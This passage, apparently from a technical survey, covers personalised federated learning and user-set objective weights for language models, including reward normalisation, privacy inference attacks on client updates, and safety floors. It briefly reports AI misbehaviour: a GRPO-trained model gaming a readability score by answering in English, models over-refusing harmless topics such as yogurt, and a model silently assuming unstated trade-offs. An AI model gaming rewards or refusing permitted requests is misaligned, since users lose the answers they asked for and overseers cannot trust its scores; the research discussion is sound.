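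Park and colleagues' method still has to learn each rater's k personal numbers. They prove that, in the worst case, the resulting loss in reward shrinks no faster than √(k/N), where N is the number of comparisons from that rater. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many comparisons from that rater, however many other raters take part. If users accurately state their weights over known objectives, these comparisons aren't needed.

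### When averaging beats training alone

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out exactly when clients gain from sharing in simple problems such as estimating an average. If all clients have the same number of examples, averaging helps when that number is less than the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the clients' true values. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of clients.

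In one case, the threshold is ten examples per client. If three clients have five examples each, their expected error is 2.0 when each trains alone and 1.3 when they share a model. If they have 25 examples each, the error is 0.4 when they train alone and 0.8 when they share.

Clients with different amounts of data may do best with different partners. If two clients have five examples each and a third has 25, the two small clients do best as a pair, with an error of 1.50 each. Adding the large client raises their error to 1.55, because an average weighted by data lies close to the large client's model. Donahue and Kleinberg also prove that the best blend of a client's own model and the average always has a lower expected error than the client's own model. This expectation is taken over many possible clients, so the blend may still be worse for a client with unusual needs.

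Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a threshold for a much wider class of problems. Take m clients with n examples each, and let R² be the average squared distance between the clients' best models and the mean of those models. Ignoring constant factors, the errors are:

- 1/(mn) + R² for federated averaging
- 1/n for training alone
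- 1/(mn) + the smaller of R² and 1/n for the best method possible in the worst case

Federated averaging therefore achieves the best possible rate when R² is below about 1/n, and training alone does when R² is above that. With 100 clients and 400 examples each, for instance, 1/n is 0.0025, which is also the error the formulas give for training alone. If R² is 0.0001, the error for federated averaging is 0.000125, a twentieth of that. If R² is 0.01, it is about 0.01, four times the error from training alone.

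The theorem requires losses that are smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which rules out most neural networks. It also assumes that clients have similar amounts of data and that the differences between them come from that data. It doesn't cover differences in the weights that clients state, though a similar threshold seems likely there because different weights also move clients' best models apart.

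When developers can measure test error, Chen and colleagues suggest training both ways and keeping whichever model does better. They warn that these two methods may not be enough in practice, because the theorem ignores constant factors.

The gain from blending is one of those constant factors. In the quadratic example, the best blend can at most halve the error of the better of the two extremes, however many users there are. If 100 users had weights with the same variance as the original three, training alone would give an error of 0.16, averaging 0.108 and the best blend 0.065, while pooled objectives would give 0.0016. The theorem still holds because its limit applies to methods that must learn from data how clients differ, and in this example the users have already stated how they differ.

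### What later work adds

Chen and colleagues also analysed a version of FedProx that lets clients keep their own models. It minimises the average of

Lᵢ(θᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θᵢ‖²

where Lᵢ is client i's loss, θᵢ is that client's model and θ is a shared model. At λ = 0 the clients train alone, and a very large λ forces them all to use θ. In the quadratic example, λ = 2 produces the half-and-half blend. Chen and colleagues could not show that this method achieves the best rate when clients differ moderately, but they conjectured that it does.

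*Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) proves that the models minimising this formula do achieve the best rate for every client if λ suits the differences between clients. Its assumptions about the losses are similar.

They also found that closer sharing takes more communication. If the loss is up to 100 times as curved in some directions as in others, the bound on the number of rounds grows as much as a hundredfold as λ increases from zero. Total computation stays about the same because clients who share less do more work between rounds.

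Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm with neural networks on clients whose data were fairly similar. On CIFAR-10 photographs, clients that trained alone reached 62.4 per cent accuracy, those that shared strongly reached 73.0 and a single shared model reached 80.4. Personalisation lowered accuracy here, as the theory predicts for similar clients. In tests with more varied clients, less sharing gave lower error and faster training.

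### Costs by method

Personalised methods also differ in storage, communication and computation. In the table, m is the number of objectives, and the last column shows what a new user must provide.

| Method | Models kept | Communication in each round | Server's or developer's work | Extra cost per answer | Needed from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | One per user | None | None | None | Enough data to train a model |
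| Federated averaging | One | One model each way per client | One average per round | None | Nothing |
| FedPref | One per user | One model each way per client | Compare all pairs in each group, then average for each client | None | Data for a training run |
| FedFew | K | K models each way per client | K weighted averages per round | None | Enough examples to choose a model |
| APO | One per group and one per adapted user | One model each way per participating client | Group the clients once, then average within groups | A small model rewrites each answer | Stated weights and examples (20 in the tests) |
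| Preference-conditioned language model | One | None if training is central | Train on many sets of weights | A slightly longer prompt | Stated weights |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | None if training is central | Train m specialists, then average for each set of weights | None | Stated weights |
| MOD | One per objective | None if training is central | Train m specialists | About m times the computation | Stated weights |

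FedPref compares every pair of clients in a group, so the computation grows quickly with group size. Twenty clients form 190 pairs, but 1,000 clients form 499,500, and each comparison covers every layer of the model. Splitting the clients into smaller groups reduces the number of pairs, but all clients start in one group.

The last three methods need no examples from a new user because the developers have already collected the data. They need enough data on every objective, and in some cases a reward model for each. Without examples from the user, they also rely on the user stating weights that match what they want.

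### What a client's updates reveal

FedPref's server receives every client's model, which can reveal the client's preference weights even though the server never receives them directly. In the quadratic example without noise, a user's loss has slope 2(x − 1 + w) at x, where w is the user's weight on the first loss. If a client reports a slope of 0.8 at x = 0.5, its w must be 0.9. For a neural network, a server that can estimate each objective's gradient could try to infer the weights by looking for the mixture of gradients that best matches the client's update.

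*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper, treats privacy leaks from gradients as statistical inference, in which an attacker observes gradients and estimates a hidden variable. That variable could be a user's preference weights. Methods that group clients by their updates already rely on a rough version of this inference, since they work only if similar updates indicate similar weights.

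The closest direct evidence concerns clients' data rather than their weights. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *PPA*, showed that a server can often tell which category is most common in a client's data, such as the type of product a shop sells most. The attack works as follows:

1. The server trains the client's model a little further on a few public examples of each category.
2. It measures how much the model changes. A category that the client has seen often causes little change.
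3. A classifier, which the server has trained on public data, uses these measurements to guess the most common category.
4. The server sends the client an average of models that react very differently to that category, which makes the pattern clearer in the next round.

The attack identified the best-selling product type for 78 per cent of shops and the most common facial expression in users' photographs in 88 per cent of cases. It also worked with 100 users, at 83 per cent accuracy.

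In ordinary federated averaging, clients could in principle detect step 4 by comparing the models they receive. Zhou and colleagues point out that this check fails in personalised learning because clients expect to receive different models.

*Hear No Evil* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of a different threat, in which a malicious server reconstructs a client's training examples. Reconstruction is difficult when each update averages over a large batch of examples, and clients can check the model they receive for signs of tampering before training it. But large batches don't hide preference weights in the same way, because a user applies the same weights to every example. Averaging removes differences between the examples and leaves the effect of the weights.

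### What protective noise costs

The usual formal protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a client sends. Clients typically cap each example's influence on the gradient and then add random noise. The parameter ε measures the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values give more protection.

Zhou and colleagues tested this defence on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Guessing would identify the most common category 10 per cent of the time.

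| Protection | Attack accuracy, digits | Model accuracy, digits | Attack accuracy, photographs | Model accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 97% | 80% |
| ε = 19.38 | 75% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| ε = 4.85 | 24% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| ε = 1.21 | 10% | 17% | 57% | 55% |

On digits, the noise stopped the attack only when it also made the model nearly useless. On photographs, the attack still succeeded more than half the time with the strongest protection. One likely reason is that this form of privacy protects single records, while the most common category is a property of the whole dataset. A user's weights also affect every record, so protecting records individually doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret.

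Noise also makes it harder to group clients. Suppose two clients' updates would be identical without noise, and each client adds independent noise as large as the update itself. In a large model, the cosine similarity between the two updates falls from 1 to about 0.5. If the noise is three times as large, the similarity is only about 0.1, which a server would struggle to distinguish from the roughly −0.1 between two clients with opposite updates.

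Encryption can hide individual updates while still letting the server compute their average. Zhou and colleagues say their attack can't work directly on encrypted updates, but they also say encryption adds substantial computation and communication. Encryption would also prevent FedPref's server from comparing clients unless the comparison could run on encrypted data.

Privacy noise also changes how much clients should share. In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied organisations such as hospitals that each add noise to protect their own records. Because the noise is independent, averaging the organisations' models cancels part of it. On one dataset, training alone beat federated averaging without privacy protection, but federated averaging did better once protection was added. In the quadratic example, noise that raised σ²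 from 0.16 to 0.64 would move the best blend from 50 to 80 per cent sharing. Protecting users' data would then give them less of the trade-off they asked for.

Some forms of personalisation work poorly with this noise. Liu and colleagues found that a final round of local training may not help, because the client adds new noise that no later averaging cancels. When clients test several shared models on their own data, each test also weakens the privacy guarantee. FedFew has clients do this in every round, so it would probably have the same problem. Liu and colleagues got better results by keeping each client's model close to the average throughout training, which needs no extra access to the data.

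That approach still requires someone to choose λ, and each value they try on private data further weakens the privacy guarantee. In some of Liu and colleagues' calculations, trying an average of ten values weakened it so much that clients would have done better to skip the search and use plain averaging or train alone.

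## When a stated weight does not mean what the user intends

A personalised model can follow a user's weights exactly and still give that user the wrong trade-off. Weights multiply scores, so their effect depends on the scale used for each score. Suppose helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10 and caution from 0 to 1, and the model must choose between an answer with the top helpfulness score and 0 for caution, and one with 0 for helpfulness and the top caution score. With weight w on caution and 1 − w on helpfulness, the cautious answer wins only if w > 10(1 − w), which means w must be above about 0.909. A user who sets w to 0.8 therefore gets the answer that scores 0 on caution.

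### Putting rewards on the same scale

In training, a reward's spread matters more than its official range. Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

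Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that rewards with a larger spread have more influence on this signal. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are 0.20 and 0.98. Weighting the rewards 0.8 and 0.2 changes these correlations only to 0.62 and 0.78, so the reward the user cares less about still has more influence.

Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them up. The user's weights have to be applied after this step, because multiplying a reward by 0.8 beforehand also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.8, and dividing by that standard deviation cancels the weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) also describes this problem.

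Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time. When the two rewards were normalised separately, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69 per cent of the time.

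Normalising each reward separately can also distort a user's weights. Suppose four answers score 2, 8, 2 and 8 for helpfulness and 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 for caution. After normalisation, a difference of 0.01 in caution counts as much as a difference of 6 in helpfulness. On a prompt where the answers differ more in caution, the same weights produce a different trade-off between the two. If the 0.01 difference is noise, the model learns from it, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this problem gets worse as the variation in rewards shrinks. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that dividing by each group's standard deviation generally changes the training objective.

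*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from sample answers, and keeps them fixed. The rewards therefore trade off against each other at the same rate for every prompt, but the developers' choice of sample answers sets that rate.

Leaving out the division is also risky. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to use software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Without the division, the model got better at using the tools but never produced the required format. It got the format right 76 per cent of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, and 81 per cent with separate normalisation.

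### When changing a weight changes little

Even with normalised rewards, an easy objective can dominate a hard one. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. With weights scaled to sum to 1, a user could have moved from 0.5 on each objective to 0.67 on correctness and 0.33 on length with almost no effect on that share.

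The researchers then rewarded short answers only if they were also correct. Lowering the weight on length now produced steadily more long answers. In the version with separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The new reward puts correctness ahead of length. That is harmless here, because nobody wants a short wrong answer, but if the two goals were helpfulness and caution, the developer would be deciding which comes first.

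Changing a weight also has little effect when the objectives barely conflict, as in the tests with Reddit summaries. If the losses are x² and (x − 0.1)², the best x for any weight lies between 0 and 0.1, where neither loss exceeds 0.01. Lowering the weight on the first loss from 0.9 to 0.1 only moves x from 0.01 to 0.09. To a user, this looks the same as a model that ignores the weights. Developers can tell the two apart by training a separate model for each extreme weighting and checking whether those models differ.

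Where there is a real trade-off, equal changes in the weights can still have unequal effects. In the earlier example with losses x² and 4(x − 1)², weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first loss give x = 0.31, 0.80 and 0.97, so the first change moves the model almost three times as far as the second. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain that a weight corresponds to a slope of the Pareto front. On a nearly straight stretch the slope hardly changes, so a small change in the weights moves the model across the whole stretch. At a sharp bend, many different weights give almost the same point.

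To offer x = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 in this example, a developer would need weights of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.57 on the first loss. A slider could therefore show evenly spaced outcomes and convert each one to the weight it needs, but the developer would have to map the front first.

### Four meanings of 0.8 and 0.2

The methods in earlier sections also disagree about what a user's numbers ask for. Take the losses x² and (x − 1)² + 0.2, so that no model can bring the second below 0.2, and define each reward as 1 minus the loss. The same weights then lead to four different models:

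| Convention | What 0.8 and 0.2 ask for | x | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Accept up to 4 points of the second loss to avoid 1 point of the first | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Target rewards | Get as close as possible to rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Worst weighted shortfall | Make the larger of the two weighted shortfalls as small as possible | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
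| Balanced weighted losses | Make the second loss exactly 4 times the first | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

If a user means the stated weights as a rate of exchange but the system balances weighted losses, the user gets the model that suits weights of 0.62 and 0.38 and can't detect the mistake from the numbers.

As with MOC, target rewards can be lower than what a model could achieve. With equal weights, the targets are 0.5 and 0.5, although the model at x = 0.5 earns 0.75 and 0.55. He and colleagues set targets for rewards because they think reinforcement learning losses don't reflect how well a model performs.

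Balanced losses can be impossible to reach. In this example, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 require the first loss to be nine times the second, but no value of x makes it more than six times as large. Yang, Yuan and Yang acknowledge this problem in their work on APO, and when it occurs they look instead for the point on the front closest to the requested balance.

Chebyshev scalarisation scores each outcome by its worst weighted shortfall and picks the outcome with the lowest score. A shortfall is the distance between an outcome and the best achievable value on an objective. Like PraFFL's similar rule, this method can select compromises that a weighted sum skips. The three options from earlier have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), so the best achievable reward on each objective is 1. At equal weights, each extreme option has a worst weighted shortfall of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the middle option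 wins with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The middle option wins whenever the weight on the first objective is between 0.375 and 0.625.

The drawback is that only the worst shortfall counts. With equal weights, an option with rewards of (0.4, 0.5) would tie with the middle option, even though it is better on one objective and no worse on the other. Developers can break such ties with a weighted sum.

Training can also make a model depart from the convention it is supposed to follow. Some methods correct each training step to reduce conflict between objectives. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that in language models this correction can favour the objective the user cares less about. They cap each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, uncapped shares of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2,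 so the second objective supplies 40 per cent of the correction instead of 70.

### Scores that miss what the user cares about

A weight on readability is really a weight on a readability score. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' examples, the model trained with ordinary GRPO got a Japanese readability score of 0.99 by answering in English. Normalisation stopped readability from dominating but didn't fix the score, so a user who put nearly all the weight on readability might still get answers in English.

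A score can also be reasonable on average but wrong for a particular person. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used a dataset in which people had rated pairs of answers both overall and on separate criteria. They applied a rule that picks an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With a rater's own criterion scores, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6 per cent of cases. With other raters' average scores, it did so in 28.8 per cent.

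The rule involves no weights, so better weights couldn't have fixed this. Scores from a single other rater caused a similar increase, which rules out averaging as the explanation. People disagreed about how good the answers were on each criterion. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings of helpfulness may therefore misjudge what one user finds helpful, even if it applies that user's weight perfectly.

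### Can people state their weights?

Decision researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly with choices such as which flat to rent. Suppose a tenant would accept ten more minutes of commuting to save €100 in rent, and the available flats differ by up to 30 minutes in commuting time and €200 in rent. The €200 difference is worth 20 minutes to the tenant, so rent should get a weight of 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4. If rents differed by up to €1,500, the weight should be 150/(150 + 30) = 0.83. The tenant's values are the same in both cases, but each weight covers the whole range from worst to best, so it must grow with that range.

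People don't adjust their weights enough. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking:

- Direct rating asks how important each attribute is.
- Swing weighting asks how much it would be worth to move each attribute from its worst level to its best.
- The trade-off method asks people to adjust options until they like them equally.

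Weights from direct ratings didn't change with the range at all, and weights from the other two methods changed less than they should have. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found that people adjust their weights too little. Monat, in *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis*, warns that scales based only on the options at hand exaggerate small differences, much as normalising within a group of answers does.

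An instruction such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful" is a direct rating, and people in Fischer's experiments ignored ranges when they gave direct ratings. Users of a language model also have less information than the tenant, who can see the rents, because they usually don't know the range of either reward or how the developers normalised it.

The wording of the questions also affects the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to make trade-offs between flats. The resulting weights depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both kinds of question reduced the bias.

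Preferences also change with the situation. He et al. note that people may want empathy in one context and efficiency in another. A user who wants blunt comments on code may want tact in a condolence letter, so weights saved in a profile could be accurate for one task but wrong for another.

### Learning weights from choices

A system can show users sample outcomes and infer the weights from their choices instead of asking for numbers. The submarine's shallow, middle and deep dives score (9, 1), (7, 7) and (1, 9) for short distance and treasure. If a user prefers the middle dive to the shallow one, then 7 > 9w + (1 − w), so the weight w on distance is below 0.75. If the user also prefers the middle dive to the deep one, w is above 0.25, so two easy choices have halved the range of possible weights.

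*QUIVER* (2026) combines such choices with a harder kind of question, where the user adjusts one outcome until it is as good as another. If the user raises the shallow dive's treasure score from 1 to 3 to make it as good as the middle dive, then 9w + 3(1 − w) = 7 and w = 0.67. One answer gives an exact weight, but the question takes more thought and people may answer imprecisely.

Users can also set limits. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), they state the level each objective must reach and the level they would like it to reach. After two rounds of feedback, participants in a user study were closer to their best trade-off with this method than with pairwise choices or full rankings, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05 for both). The advantage over partial rankings wasn't statistically significant. Participants trusted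 the method more than the alternatives, but setting exact numbers on sliders may have taken more effort.

He and colleagues suggest that a small translation module could turn ordinary language into weights, but the module could invent a trade-off the user never stated. Pan and colleagues gave language models two answers and a list of criteria, without indicating which criteria mattered more. In 29.8 per cent of 400 cases where the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice. A more careful system would choose only when every set of weights consistent with the user's past choices gives the same answer, and would otherwise ask the user another question.

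### May users set safety to zero?

In a weighted sum, a weight of zero removes an objective from training. Lee and colleagues point out that the resulting model may miss improvements on that objective that would not worsen the others. For example, if a user gives harmlessness a weight of zero and two answers are equally helpful, training does not favour the safer one. APO requires all weights to be above zero, but a user could still enter 0.001.

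A minimum weight on safety doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. Suppose one answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 6 and 8. If the system requires a weight of at least 0.3 on safety, a user who chooses 0.3, leaving 0.7 for helpfulness, still gets the unsafe answer, because its weighted total is 7.0 and the other's is 6.6. Requiring a safety score of at least 5 would exclude the unsafe answer whatever the weights.

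Some requests have no sensible compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" followed by a question about how to make a bomb. A user who cares mostly about harmlessness presumably doesn't want partial instructions.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, treat safety as a constraint that comes before any weights. They fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful answers, work out which parameters changed most, and shift the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. Users can then weight sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, but not safety. Banerjee and colleagues call the constraint hard, although shifting parameters can't rule out harmful answers, only make them less likely.

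Someone has to set any such floor. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers: national and international rules come first, the organisations that provide a model can add their own restrictions, and users personalise its behaviour within what remains. They argue that personalisation can give people more autonomy and serve groups that a single standard overlooks, but can also increase polarisation, dependence on the model and malicious use.

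The case for narrow control is strongest when other people could get hurt, because the weights express only the user's priorities and the person at risk has no say in them. The case for wide control is stronger when the main risk is to the user, because adults make many risky choices for themselves. A strict floor can also do harm. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a bare refusal abandons people in distress when they most need support, and a developer's safety score can go badly wrong, as it did with the models that refused to discuss yogurt. A floor is also a compromise shared by all users, so a badly chosen one brings back the original problem for anyone whose reasonable requests fall below it.

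Respecting users' choices is a weaker reason to act on a stated weight of zero when that number is unreliable. The experiments on flats suggest that users may give safety a low weight partly because of how the system asked the question. To check, a system could show the user two sample answers, one with the safety weight at zero and one with it higher, and ask which they prefer.
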